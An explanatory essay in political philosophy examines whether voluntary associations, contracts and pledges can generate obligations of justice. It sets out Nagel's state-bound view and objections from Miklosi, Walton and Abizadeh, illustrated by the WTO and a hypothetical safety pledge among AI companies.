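# Whether voluntary associations and pledges can generate obligations of justice

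## What is an obligation of justice, and what makes an association voluntary?

People who join a club, sign a contract or make a public promise voluntarily take on duties. Political philosophers disagree about whether any of these are duties of justice. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that justice applies only within bodies that claim the right to impose their decisions by force, above all the state, and so does not apply to voluntary associations or contracts. His opponents reply that giving one's word, working together or accepting benefits can be enough to create duties of justice. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly about the word "justice", which the two sides do not always use in the same sense.

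Philosophers have mostly debated this question in relation to trade and poverty between countries, but it arises wherever people or governments take on rules that no common ruler imposes. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, administers trade rules for governments that have each agreed to join. In September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on the control of advanced AI, which has no legal force but which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (September 2026). The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was a joint statement, short of a treaty, by governments meeting in England about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

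### Duties to someone in particular

A worker who has finished her week has a right to her wages, and her employer owes her a duty to pay them. If the employer keeps the money, it wrongs her in particular, and she can complain in a way that a disapproving passer-by cannot. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) called this sort of right a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.

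Some claims exist without any agreement, such as a child's claim against everyone else not to be abused. By contrast, someone who makes a promise gives the other person a new claim against her. In doing so she exercises what Hohfeld called a "power", the ability to change what people owe one another. The other person can also waive the claim, which frees her from the obligation.

Philosophers still disagree about what makes a duty owed to one person and not to another. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so they look for the person who can insist on performance or waive it. Interest theorists look for the person whose good the right serves. On both theories, wages are owed to the worker. The theories can lead to different answers when two firms make a promise to each other to protect people outside both firms, since the firms control the promise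 but the outsiders have the most to lose from a breach.

### The broad sense

John Stuart Mill held that a duty is one of justice when it corresponds to a right held by some particular person. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he began by listing what people commonly call unjust: taking what the law gives someone, withholding what someone has a moral right to, treating people in ways they don't deserve, breaking faith, and showing favour where it is inappropriate. In each he found a wrong and "some assignable person who is wronged". He thought a failure of generosity wrongs no such person, because although everyone ought to practise charity, no particular person can demand it of another as his due.

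An obligation of justice in the broad sense is a duty to someone who has a right to its performance and can complain of being wronged by a breach. Promises easily fit this definition. Mill put breaking faith on his list without asking whether a state backed the engagement, and he included disappointing expectations that people raise by their conduct, if they do so "knowingly and voluntarily". He thought that a stronger obligation of justice could override such a duty, and that the person to whom it was owed could forfeit his claim by his own behaviour. But if a promise gives someone a right, a purely voluntary act can create an obligation of justice in the broad sense, and accepting this does not require rejecting anything Nagel says about inequality.

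Part of Mill's account does involve force. He traced the word "just" back to words for law and command, and he held that people call something a duty only where they think others might rightfully exact it, as one exacts a debt. To have a right, he wrote, is "to have something which society ought to defend me in the possession of". The encyclopedia's entry on rights finds this weak as an account of ordinary usage, because people have said for centuries that God has a right to command, presumably without meaning that society ought to protect God's possession of that right. The entry reads Mill more charitably, as laying down a definition that suits his wider theory. Even taken at face value, the definition concerns what society *ought* to protect, and Mill allowed education and public opinion to do the protecting as well as law, so on his view a right can exist before any court does.

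According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, obligations of justice are usually enforceable, but not by definition. Parents who give their children presents, for example, ought to treat them fairly, yet nobody may force them to. If a duty of justice can exist where nobody may enforce it, the lack of an enforcer does not by itself show that a pledge falls outside justice. Conversely, in an extreme emergency it may be right to force people to do more than justice requires.

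### Fairness among participants, and socioeconomic justice

Neighbours who set out to clean up a park they expect to enjoy each owe a share of the work. The encyclopedia's entry on justice counts this among the duties of justice that nobody doubts, although the project is informal and no authority ordered it. Fairness among participants is what members of a shared scheme owe one another in dividing its benefits and burdens. It is comparative, because each neighbour's share of the digging depends on how many others turn up. What is owed under a promise need not be comparative. If someone has promised John the whole pie, he can claim all of it, however many other people would like a slice.

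People can agree that fairness applies and still disagree about what it requires. Mill asked whether the more skilled members of a co-operative workshop should earn more. One side says that all who do their best are equally deserving. The other says that the skilled member produced more of the joint result, so withholding his larger share is a kind of robbery. Mill thought that appeals to justice could not decide between them and that social utility should. Yet both sides assume that members of a co-operative can treat one another unjustly, even though membership is voluntary.

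Not every beneficial exchange amounts to a shared scheme, however. The spice trade, for example, did not turn East and West into a single enterprise. The philosopher Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), held that trade does not create duties of fair play merely by benefiting both sides.

Nagel's idea of socioeconomic justice is more demanding. It requires that shared institutions not produce arbitrary inequalities among the people subject to them. An inequality is arbitrary in this sense if it results from things people cannot control. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (Miklosi 2016) gives parents' wealth, sex and native talent as examples. A woman born poor in a rich country can object on this ground to its tax laws and schools even if nobody has lied to her, robbed her or shirked a common task. Under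 Nagel's political conception of justice, people can make that objection only if they are subject to a common coercive authority that acts in their name.

One can consistently affirm obligations of justice in the broad sense and deny that socioeconomic justice applies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice points out, if Bill steals Alice's computer, her claim to get it back does not depend on her having had a fair share of resources to begin with. Bill must return it even if she is richer than she deserves. The same is true of contracts. A company in a rich country that has agreed a price with a supplier in a poor one wrongs the supplier if it does not pay. Someone can firmly believe this and also believe that the income gap between the two countries is not unjust in itself, because the first judgement is about what one party did to another, whereas the second is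 about a pattern of shares and whether any institution has to answer for it. The demands of socioeconomic justice are only one kind of claim that people can have on each other, so the other kinds can still hold between two parties when this one does not.

Nagel uses the word "justice" narrowly. The entry on international distributive justice places him at the extreme end of the theorists who tie justice to the state, because he denies that any claims of justice hold beyond it. Yet he accepts that people everywhere have duties to prevent others from starving or being assaulted or murdered, and he calls these duties humanitarian. Mill would have called the duty not to murder one of the plainest duties of justice, since he put wrongful aggression first among the clear cases of injustice. The two therefore disagree only about whether to call the duty not to murder foreigners a duty of justice.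 Nagel's substantive claim is that a foreigner cannot object to an inequality simply because it is arbitrary. The encyclopedia's entry on justice describes views like his in broader terms, on which outsiders may still have claims of justice, though not claims to be treated as well as insiders.

### Coercion, authority and three tests of voluntariness

Coercion means getting people to do something by force, or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Authority is a claimed right to direct others and be obeyed. A robber with a knife coerces his victim but does not think she has a duty to hand over her purse. A tax office also threatens people, but it claims that they owe the money and would do wrong to keep it. Authority can also work with very little force, as when chess players accept the ruling of an arbiter who could not physically force them to comply.

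The claim may be false, but what matters for Nagel's argument is that it is made. In its treatment of political authority, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes morally legitimate authority from authority in a merely descriptive sense. It also lists three things the word can mean: morally justified coercion, the capacity to impose duties, and the right to rule. On Miklosi's reading, a group that acts in its members' name not only forces them to behave in certain ways but also claims a right to do so. A state uses coercion both when it makes its citizens buy health insurance and when it sends a covert force to topple a foreign government, but in the second case it does not ask the foreigners to recognise a duty to obey.

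A voluntary association is a body whose members join by choice and may leave, and which does not claim a right to rule non-members. "By choice" is hard to define. Under one test, which considers only entry, members join by choice if they agreed to join as adults, without force or deceit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, Mill attached roughly those conditions to the freedom to unite with others. Most citizens were born into their state, so their membership fails this test.

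Yet a person can agree to join and still have had little choice. Most employees sign their contracts without being threatened, but many would face severe hardship if they did not work at all, and the entry on freedom of association reports that Marxists wonder how free such decisions can be. So it makes sense to also ask whether the person had an acceptable alternative to joining. People who agree on all the facts about a job offer may still disagree about how bad an alternative must be before it is unacceptable.

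Whether an association is voluntary also depends on how hard it is to leave. Citizens may leave their country if they have the resources, but they will then come under the jurisdiction of another state. Leaving can also become harder after someone has joined freely. A manufacturer that adopts a common technical standard while several are competing may find ten years later that nobody will buy equipment built to any other. Conversely, someone baptised as an infant did not choose her church, but in many places she can stop attending without much difficulty.

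Much of the argument about the WTO depends on which of these tests people apply. A review of Aaron James's book on fair trade, published by the Carnegie Council, applies the entry test when it raises the suspicion that the organisation's rules cannot be unjust because no country has to submit to them. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, quoted in the entry on international distributive justice, consider the alternatives and the cost of exit. They conclude that "opting out is not a real option", since a country outside would lose its access to world markets and grow poor. Both positions can be accurate descriptions of the WTO, because governments did agree to join and many could not afford to stay out or leave. They conflict only if "voluntary" has to mean one thing, and anyone who infers from countries' agreement to join that they have no complaint needs to explain why the other two tests do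 not matter.

### Four companies and the residents

Suppose four companies build frontier AI models. Companies A, B and C publish a pledge that none of them will release a model above a stated level of risk. No law requires the pledge, and no court or agency will punish a company that breaks it. Company D does not sign. The residents, the people who live where the models will be used, also signed nothing and nobody asked them, but they will bear much of the harm if a company releases a dangerous model.

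A year later, A's newest model tests above the line and A releases it anyway. B and C have each held back a model and lost customers by doing so. They seem to have a complaint against A, which could be that A broke its word to them, or that it benefited from their restraint and then refused to bear its share of the burden. The residents may say that A wronged them too. If they are right, it matters whether the pledge gave them that claim or whether they would have had it anyway. D, meanwhile, has released a model that is just as dangerous to the residents, but D broke no promise, and it may have picked up the customers B and C lost.

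Suppose too that the owners of all four companies grow rich while the residents are left with the risk. The residents could complain that the arrangement divides benefits and burdens unfairly, but it is not obvious that a pledge about safety gives them standing to make that complaint, or that they need a pledge to make it. It is also unclear how much A's reasons for signing matter. If A signed only because a government had hinted at a much harsher law, it chose to sign but perhaps had no acceptable alternative. B and C still relied on A's word, and the residents never had a choice.

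## Why does Nagel hold that justice does not apply to voluntary associations?

Nagel published his argument in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005; authorised Spanish translation, *El problema de la justicia global*, 2015). He accepts that "justice" in a broad sense covers the conduct of war and the most basic human rights, but his question is about socioeconomic justice. He asks whether the gap between rich and poor countries is unjust in the way that a similar gap inside one country would be. Clubs and contracts are relevant because he thinks today's international institutions are more like them than like states.

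Nagel favours the political conception, on which a common government is an existence condition of justice, so it must be in place before any demand of socioeconomic justice arises. Cosmopolitans, such as Peter Singer and Charles Beitz, hold instead that everyone owes fairness to everyone else and that states are tools for providing it. For them a common government is an instrumental condition of justice. People need it to achieve justice, so justice may require them to create it. Nagel compares the duties of citizens to those of family life. Nobody has to marry or have children, but people who do take on new obligations. In the same way, citizens owe one another equal treatment but have no duty to form a state with foreigners so as to owe it to them too.

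Nagel says he finds it difficult to choose between cosmopolitanism and the political conception. He thinks the political conception is probably correct, but he does not try to refute cosmopolitanism. He admits that the political conception is convenient for people in rich countries, but says this does not make it false.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The right principles for regulating something depend on what kind of thing it is.
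2. Arbitrary inequalities are not unjust everywhere, but only among people who stand in a particular relation.
3. People stand in that relation when a body imposes rules on them by force, acts in their name and expects them to accept its authority.
4. Voluntary associations, contracts and today's international institutions do not treat individuals in this way.
5. So the fact that one of them produces arbitrary inequalities does not make it unjust.

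The third step is a moral claim and the fourth is mostly a factual one. In *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, Walton (2009) accepts the moral claim for the sake of argument but denies that international institutions lack the relevant kind of authority. Anyone who wants to extend justice beyond the state can therefore dispute either step. If the WTO came to rule individuals as a state does, Nagel's own principle would make it answerable for the inequalities it produced.

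### Rawls on the basic structure

Nagel starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they make the prospects of the worst-off class as good as possible. Rawls applied it to the "basic structure" of society, the main legal, political and economic institutions that together shape people's chances in life. As Nagel stresses, Rawls did not intend it to govern personal conduct, relations between countries or the running of private associations. A chess club that spends most of its money on coaching its best players does not breach the difference principle, even if its weakest players would gain more from the coaching.

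Rawls thought that the right principle for a thing depends on its nature, and he used this idea against utilitarians. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, but it does not follow that a society may make one person suffer so that another gains more, because a society is made up of separate people with separate lives. Nagel contrasts Rawls's approach with what the philosopher Liam Murphy calls monism, the view that the same basic principles must apply both to institutions and to people's choices. Nagel sees nothing inconsistent in rejecting monism, but he accepts that anyone who does so must explain what difference between two cases calls for different principles. Rawls treats states differently from clubs on the grounds that a state controls the whole framework of its citizens' lives.

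Even inside a state, the difference principle does not apply to every transaction. It concerns the prospects of people born into different classes, and two people from the same class may have very different incomes because of their choices. Citizens do not have to treat each other as equals when they trade. According to Nagel, the system of law that makes their trades possible and protects the results is what needs justification. Socioeconomic justice therefore applies indirectly to a contract between two companies in the same country, through the tax and property law behind it.

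### Subjects and joint authors

Nobody deserves to be born in a particular country, just as nobody deserves to be born into a particular family. Nagel admits that this makes his position look odd, since he uses membership of a state, which is itself arbitrary, to decide which other arbitrary differences are unjust. He cannot explain why membership has this role by pointing to how much the state affects people's lives. A rich country's immigration rules have enormous effects on people in poor countries, but he does not think the rich country must give their interests the same weight as those of its own citizens.

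Nagel argues that citizens have a distinctive double role. They are subject to rules that the state imposes by force, and they are also the rules' "putative joint authors", because the state makes the rules in their name. They are only putative authors because most citizens have never agreed to the system and many would vote against parts of it. The state still expects them to accept its authority when they disagree, and to keep its institutions going by obeying the law. Nagel infers that if those institutions allow arbitrary inequalities, citizens share responsibility for the inequalities, "even though the responsibility has been simply handed to us". Each citizen therefore has standing to ask why she should accept them. If nobody can answer her, he thinks, the demand that she cooperate is merely coercion.

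The woman born poor in a rich country is in this position. She must respect property laws that protect other people's inherited houses, and the officials who enforce those laws claim to act for her as well as for the owners. The same state also uses force against a foreigner it turns away at the border, but the border guard does not claim to act in her name, and Nagel thinks the state does not ask her to accept the policy as her own. The state need only show that the policy does not violate her human rights to justify it to her. He allows that refusing entry can violate those rights in extreme cases, such as those covered by the rules on political asylum.

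On Nagel's view, people can be joint authors of a legal system without having a vote. The legal scholar Robert Post asked him whether people under colonial rule or military occupation can make demands of socioeconomic justice, and Nagel answered that they can. He says that a colonial government that claims political authority does not purport to rule by force alone. It expects its subjects to support a legal system that is supposed to serve their interests, and in that sense it imposes the system in their name. This helps explain the colonial case, but rulers who don't claim to serve anyone but themselves remain a harder case.

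Some readers have found the step from responsibility to equality hard to follow. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), notes from an undergraduate course, records a student's remark that being responsible for a society's rules seems to have nothing to do with reducing arbitrary inequality. The lecturer agreed, and suspected that Nagel shifts between two claims, but could not say exactly where. The claims are that people who uphold the rules have a responsibility to reduce inequality, and that people who must obey the rules have special grounds to complain about inequality. Someone can have the responsibility without the grounds to complain, since a rich citizen shares responsibility for a law from which she only gains.

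Being able to ask for a justification also does not establish a right to equality. A government might tell the poor woman that she is safer and better off under its laws than she would be with no state. That is a justification of a sort, and Nagel needs a reason to think it insufficient. Walton argues on his behalf that, since all citizens are equally subject to rules that the state makes in their collective name, a citizen whom the rules treat as less than an equal can complain that the state has used her will to serve others. This explains well why lawmakers must give every citizen's interests the same weight. It is less clear that it rules out any particular gap in income, because people can give everyone's interests equal weight and still disagree about how much inequality to allow.

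### Clubs, contracts and the World Trade Organization

Nagel concludes that a "voluntary association or contract among independent parties" who are pursuing shared aims is not subject to justice. Only an organisation that claims to be a legitimate political authority, entitled to enforce what it decides, has to meet that standard. By "justice" he means socioeconomic justice here, as in most of the article.

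An earlier passage helps to explain why Nagel excludes voluntary associations. Unless they emigrate, citizens cannot escape their society's rules by declaring that they no longer belong to it, and other citizens may force them to comply if they try. Nagel holds that an institution people have no choice about joining must offer them terms that meet a higher standard. People who choose to join together for a shared aim do not generally have to meet a standard of equality. For example, a chess club member who dislikes how the club spends her subscription can resign, and people who never joined do not have to follow its rules.

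Nagel holds that his conclusion about associations and contracts applies even when people have strong incentives to join and would lose a lot by leaving, as he acknowledges is true of some international agreements and organisations. He thinks such associations still differ from an authority that imposes itself by force, but he does not argue further for this distinction. He in effect judges voluntariness by whether the members agreed to join and gives no weight to how bad their alternatives were, though people apply both tests to the WTO.

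Nagel accepts that world trade depends on institutions, including rules about property, debt, patents, foreign investment and tariffs, and penalties for countries that break trade agreements. But he points out that governments negotiate these rules with one another, each in its own interest. The resulting organisations act for the governments that created them, not for the individuals whose lives they affect. Any responsibility they have to a farmer in Brazil is indirect, through the Brazilian government. Nagel doubts that the rules of international trade involve enough collective action to create even weak demands of socioeconomic justice.

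Nagel considers, but does not accept, the proposal that a weaker relation creates weaker duties rather than none. His example is his own connection to the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer, through the labour and property laws of two countries, currency markets and agreements that the WTO supervises. On this proposal, he may owe that worker some concern about arbitrary inequality, though less than he owes a worker in New York. Nagel calls the suggestion natural but finds it less plausible than either cosmopolitanism or his own view. If the institutions do not act in the worker's name, he cannot see why cooperating through them should raise what people owe each other above basic humanity. Many of his critics think that cooperation does make such a difference.

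Nagel's comparison between treaties and ordinary contracts is also relevant to pledges. When two self-interested parties make a contract inside a state, taxes and property law operate in the background, and if these are just, the contract can be part of a just system. Treaties between states have no such background. He calls them "pure" contracts and says nothing guarantees that their results are just.

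Nagel recognised that international bodies differ in their power over states. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the courts of the United States, Canada and Mexico had to enforce the decisions of bodies that the treaty set up, so the three states had given up a little sovereignty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had no such power. At the time he was writing, representatives of thirteen central banks agreed there by consensus on how much capital banks should hold, and each central bank then applied the standard under its own state's authority. Nagel expected networks like this to become more important. He denied that they owe social justice to the combined citizens of the member countries, because they rely on separate states for enforcement and connect officials rather than individuals.

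### What Nagel does not deny

Nagel traces both basic human rights and humanitarian duties to our ability to put ourselves in another person's place. People must rescue those in extreme danger or need only if they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims. This duty depends on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, whereas socioeconomic justice concerns how people's positions compare. So if everyone in the poorest countries reached a decent minimum, the political conception would give no reason to redistribute wealth between countries, however large the remaining gap.

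Nagel also holds that considerations of humanity limit how hard governments may bargain. He calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidise their own farmers when this shuts poor countries' products out of the market. He adds that a state commits a secondary offence against justice if it actively helps keep a grossly unjust foreign regime in place.

Nagel accepts that pure contracts create obligations, and denies only that these obligations need the backing of socioeconomic justice. He also says that voluntary associations create special obligations among their members, and he reports without objection that Rawls counted keeping treaties among the duties of peoples to one another. He offers no theory of promising, but nothing in his argument counts against treating promissory obligation, the duty to keep one's word, as a duty of justice in the broad sense.

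His view therefore has limited consequences for the pledge that companies A, B and C made about their AI models. When A breaks the pledge, B and C can still complain that it broke its word. The residents can still object that A has put their lives in danger, since their right not to be endangered does not depend on any pledge. But the pledge gives nobody grounds to object that the owners have become much richer than the residents. If the owners and residents all live in one country, the residents can raise that objection against its tax and company law.

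### A missing theory of responsibility

Miklosi thinks that Nagel leaves gaps in this argument, and tries to fill them before criticising it. He attributes to Nagel what he calls the responsibility thesis, which holds that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is morally responsible for it. Nagel never states the thesis in this form. The reasoning behind it is that calling something unjust implies that someone ought to put it right, and it would be unfair to demand this of anyone who was not responsible for it. Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a master's thesis that Miklosi supervised, also reads Nagel as requiring that the effects of coercive rules be attributable to the people under them.

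Markets make this thesis difficult to apply. Suppose millions of shoppers switch to a cheaper brand of shirt, and a town that made the old brand grows poor. None of the shoppers did anything wrong or could have foreseen the combined effect. Their individual responsibility, added together, does not fully account for the town's poverty, which the philosopher Anna Stilz calls a responsibility shortfall. Only a group that is itself an agent could bear the remaining responsibility. On Miklosi's reading, Nagel accepts that where no such group exists, nobody is responsible for the inequality, so it is not unjust.

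To say when a group is an agent, Miklosi turns to the work of Philip Pettit. An agent has to make choices that are consistent over time, and a group can fail to do so even if every member is perfectly consistent. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose that companies A, B and C set up a panel with one representative each, to decide whether a company must hold back a new model. They agree that it must do so if, and only if, the model could cause serious harm and its safeguards are too weak. The representatives vote as follows:

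| Representative | Could the model cause serious harm? | Are its safeguards too weak? | Must the company hold it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's | Yes | No | No |
| C's | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each representative has applied the agreed rule correctly. Yet a majority thinks the model could cause serious harm, a majority thinks its safeguards are too weak, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from those two judgements. Pettit and Christian List proved in 2002 that this problem can arise under any simple, mechanical rule for deriving a group's judgements from those of its members, not only under majority voting.

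To avoid contradicting itself, the panel needs a further procedure. It could vote only on harm and safeguards and use the results to decide what the company must do. The company would then have to hold the model back, although two of the three representatives think it need not. Or the panel could let its chair decide. In either case it may reach a decision that most of its members would have rejected, and Pettit takes this as evidence that such a group is an agent distinct from its members. Miklosi adds that an agent must normally be able to carry out its choices, so the group also needs a way to make its members comply.

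In the rest of Miklosi's reconstruction, a group owes people a justification for the inequalities it produces only if they share responsibility for what it does. They share that responsibility only if the group acts in their name, and so claims authority over them. Miklosi concludes on Nagel's behalf that, since only states meet all these conditions, socioeconomic justice does not extend beyond their borders.

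If this is Nagel's argument, it excludes some voluntary arrangements more easily than others. Three companies that each promise to be careful do not form a group agent if no body makes decisions on their behalf. But the panel could be a group agent, and so could a business corporation with a board, even though people join both by choice. The demand for a central decision procedure therefore cannot explain why socioeconomic justice would never apply to a voluntary association. To explain that, Nagel has to rely on his separate claim that the higher standard applies only where people cannot choose whether to belong.

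### Miklosi's objections and a reply

Miklosi first attacks the responsibility thesis by asking whether arbitrary inequalities are bad in themselves. If they are, the people who contribute to them have some reason to set up institutions that would reduce them, even if nobody is yet to blame. Nagel accepts a similar duty elsewhere, since he thinks people without a government must create one to protect basic rights. If arbitrary inequalities are not bad in themselves, it is hard to see how an agent's responsibility for one could make it bad, because being responsible for something harmless is no ground for blame. Nagel would then have to give up the claim he most wants to keep, that such inequalities are unjust inside a state.

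Miklosi considers whether Nagel could appeal to the difference between causing an inequality and letting one continue. He argues that this difference matters only if the inequality is already bad. Nagel would then have to accept at least some duty to reduce inequality everywhere, which he shows no sign of doing.

A better reply starts from Nagel's own comparison with family life. If two children in different houses get different dinners, and both have enough, nobody has wronged either of them. If a parent gives one of her own children a much better dinner than the other for no reason, she wrongs the second child. This is wrong because a parent owes her children equal care, not because the difference is bad in itself, since it may be exactly the same in both cases. Nagel can say the same about states, because he holds that people owe equal status to anyone who shares a strong, coercive political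 community with them. The duty then comes from the relationship, and facts about responsibility only determine who has breached it. This would also explain why he sees no duty to create a world government for the sake of equality, just as parents have no duty to adopt their neighbours' children in order to feed them all alike.

In his other main objection, Miklosi grants the responsibility thesis but argues that it still does not limit justice to the state. Governments claim a right to control their borders, rather than merely doing so by force. They recognise the same right in other governments and expect foreigners to respect it. So everyone in the world is morally expected to uphold the system of separate states. By Nagel's reasoning, everyone should then be able to demand a justification for that system's effects, including the inequalities between countries.

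Nagel could answer that the system of states has no central procedure for making decisions. It is therefore not an agent by the test Miklosi uses to reconstruct Nagel's view, and cannot be responsible for how wealth is spread across the world. Each state is responsible for its own borders and may owe the foreigners it turns away a better explanation than Nagel allows, but that is much weaker than a duty of equality among all human beings. Nagel might also say that states claim only a permission to keep foreigners out, not a right to their obedience. This is less convincing because, as Miklosi observes, Nagel never makes that distinction and governments do usually claim authority over their borders.

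The family comparison protects Nagel from the objection about responsibility, but it makes his exclusion of voluntary associations harder to defend. If an orchestra pays one violinist half as much as an equally good colleague for no reason, it seems to wrong her, even though she joined by choice and may leave. Once Nagel accepts that a relationship can make an otherwise harmless inequality wrong, he needs to explain why only an unchosen relationship that others may enforce can do so.

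## Does Nagel's line between voluntary and imposed rules hold?

Even if Nagel is right that socioeconomic justice depends on a claim of authority, he may draw the line between voluntary and imposed rules in the wrong place. If some brutal rulers make no such claim, his view seems to exempt them from the requirements of socioeconomic justice. If the WTO does make one, or if what matters is whether people can avoid the rules, then some supposedly voluntary associations should be subject to those requirements.

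### Rulers who claim no authority

Suppose a general conquers a province and rules it by force alone, without claiming to act for its people or to have any right to rule. By Nagel's criterion he seems to owe them no socioeconomic justice, whereas a governor who claimed to rule on their behalf would have to justify every arbitrary inequality. In *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Abizadeh (2007) calls this perverse, as A. J. Julius had argued in 2006. A state could exempt itself from justice by dropping any pretence of being accountable to the people it coerces, and a tyrant would be less open to criticism as unjust the closer his rule came to slavery.

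The problem remains even though Nagel remarks that colonial governments do, in a sense, act in their subjects' name. Abizadeh argues that however loosely Nagel defines acting in someone's name, the condition must exclude some cases of coercion. Otherwise, it would add nothing to the requirement that there be coercion.

Nagel's defenders reply that real coercion of this kind does involve a claim that people have a duty to obey. Tyrants pass laws, hold trials and call disobedience a crime, so Nagel's criterion applies to them. Walton's Pure Tyranny case, devised against Nagel, lends this reply some support. The tyrant of Country M bans opposition, tortures his critics, keeps the people as serfs and builds monuments to himself while they starve. Walton says that the tyrant claims no right to rule. But Walton's list of the tyrant's policies includes "education for obedience to hierarchy", and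 children who are taught to obey their superiors are presumably taught that they ought to obey.

Suppose the story has no schools, only a gang that holds a country captive. Whether the gang acts unjustly then depends on what "unjust" means. Nagel can say that the gang violates basic human rights, which hold everywhere, and so commits injustice in the broad sense. He only has to deny that the captives can also object to arbitrary inequalities among themselves. This is less strange than it sounds. Kidnappers who feed one hostage better than another ought to release them both, and it would be odd to say that they owe them equal meals. A tyrant who gives up his claim to authority therefore avoids the objection about inequality, but he does so by admitting that he holds people captive, which is a worse wrong.

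This defence works only because bare force is harder to justify than authority. In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, Valentini makes that point against Nagel with the example of a highwayman, who has to justify robbing people even though he does not pretend to do it in their name. Nagel therefore cannot easily say that a state owes foreigners less justification for its border controls because it does not ask them to accept the controls as their own.

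It is also unclear why acting in people's name should increase what they can demand. It may make them complicit in whatever the state does, but Miklosi's objection about responsibility applies here too, since nobody can be complicit in something harmless. He adds that the complaint of being made party to an injustice seems to derive from the more basic complaint of those who suffer it. Nagel could appeal to his comparison with family life, but a father who refuses to acknowledge his child does not owe her any less. If states resemble families in this respect, a ruler who disowns his subjects should not owe them any less either.

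The same thought applies to the four AI companies. Suppose A announces that it is acting on behalf of humanity and D does not. By Nagel's criterion, A has not taken on a state's duties of equality, because it does not impose rules on anyone by force. But it would be just as perverse to conclude that D owes the residents less care than A does because D never claimed to act for them.

### Walton's three readings of authority

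Walton thinks Nagel uses the word "authority" for three different ideas without distinguishing them, and that none of the three both plausibly explains when justice applies and limits it to states.

On the first reading, a body has authority if citizens have authorised its power. Nagel suggests this when he says that international institutions do not ask individuals for the kind of authorisation that would oblige the institutions to treat them equally. But nobody authorised the tyrant of Country M, and many real governments have never held a free election. If authorisation were the test, justice would apply in some states and not in others, which Nagel does not believe.

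The second reading, which Walton takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is that a body has authority if it claims a right to rule and holds that people have a duty to obey. This reading is closest to Nagel's own words. Walton objects that it excuses the tyrant. He adds that some international bodies make similar claims, and names the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization and, on human rights, the United Nations. Nagel has a fair answer to part of this, since these bodies mostly address governments and have little power to enforce their rules. The labour organisation's conventions, for example, bind only the states that ratify them.

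On the third reading, a body has authority if it enforces rules that people cannot avoid without unreasonable hardship. Nagel's higher standard for institutions that people have no choice about joining also supports this reading. Threats of force can make rules unavoidable, but so can social pressure. When social pressure pushes women into giving up paid work to keep house, nobody threatens them with prison, yet Walton thinks it would be wrong to call the arrangement voluntary or exempt it from justice. On this reading, the tyrant's rule is unjust whatever he claims about himself. But Walton argues that if this reading is right, justice also applies to the WTO, because its members cannot realistically leave.

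Nagel could reply that he meant the second and third ideas together. A state both makes rules that people cannot avoid and claims that they ought to obey. Walton could answer that this combination still excuses a tyrant who makes no such claim. But if a mere captor owes his captives their freedom and not a fair distribution, the tyrant is no longer a counterexample, and Nagel can keep the combined reading. Walton's objection therefore depends largely on whether the people of Country M have a complaint about inequality in addition to their complaints about serfdom and torture. Walton is right that few would dispute that the country is unjust, but serfdom and torture are enough to explain why.

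The third reading may also include too much. In a town where every customer pays by the same card network, no shopkeeper can stay in business without accepting it. The network should perhaps charge shopkeepers fair fees, but it would be surprising if it were responsible for all the inequalities between them, as a state is. Walton rejects the idea that an institution must regulate some minimum share of people's lives before justice applies to it. He asks whether his tyrant would escape the charge of injustice by giving up control of education. The tyrant would not, but he would still control everything else, so the example doesn't show whether controlling a single area would have been enough to make him answerable.

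On a more modest version of Walton's view, a body that makes unavoidable trade rules would have to justify the inequalities those rules produce, but would not be responsible for every other difference in income between its members. This would still defeat Nagel's claim that the WTO owes no socioeconomic justice at all.

As things stand, the pledge made by A, B and C does not count as imposed in the way a state's rules are on any of the three readings. The residents did not authorise it, the companies do not claim a right to command D, and D can ignore it. But suppose the firms that rent out computing power agree to serve only companies that have signed. D would then have to sign or close. On the third reading, A, B and C would have to justify the terms of the pledge to D. If they had set the risk threshold just above the level of their own models and just below D's, for instance, they would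 need a good reason for doing so.

### The price of leaving

Walton takes his test of voluntariness from Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a choice is voluntary unless someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. David Hume expressed the idea much earlier, observing that a person who never chose to board a ship does not obey its captain voluntarily just because he is free to jump into the sea.

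WTO members agree to give one another the terms they give their "most favoured nation", so each normally faces tariffs as low as any other member does. According to Walton, a state that left would lose this protection and then lose trade to competitors that still had it. It would also find it harder to get help from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He thought the fact that no state had tried to withdraw from the WTO perhaps settled whether membership is voluntary.

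Governments have occasionally left the trade regime. It began with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 governments concluded in 1947. Four governments later withdrew: China's Nationalist government in 1950, Lebanon and Syria in 1951, and Liberia in 1953. Most countries were still outside the agreement then, so leaving meant giving up less. The WTO took over in 1995. Its members can leave on six months' notice, but none did in its first thirty years, while membership grew to 166. The United States House of Representatives rejected withdrawal by wide margins in 2000 and 2005.

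A record like this cannot settle whether membership is voluntary, because contented and trapped members would both stay. Countries' efforts to join don't settle it either. China spent fifteen years negotiating its return, which shows that it valued membership, but people also go to great lengths for things they freely want. Walton cited North Korea's isolation and Turkmenistan's poverty as examples of what happens to countries outside the WTO, but both governments had done much else to bring about those conditions.

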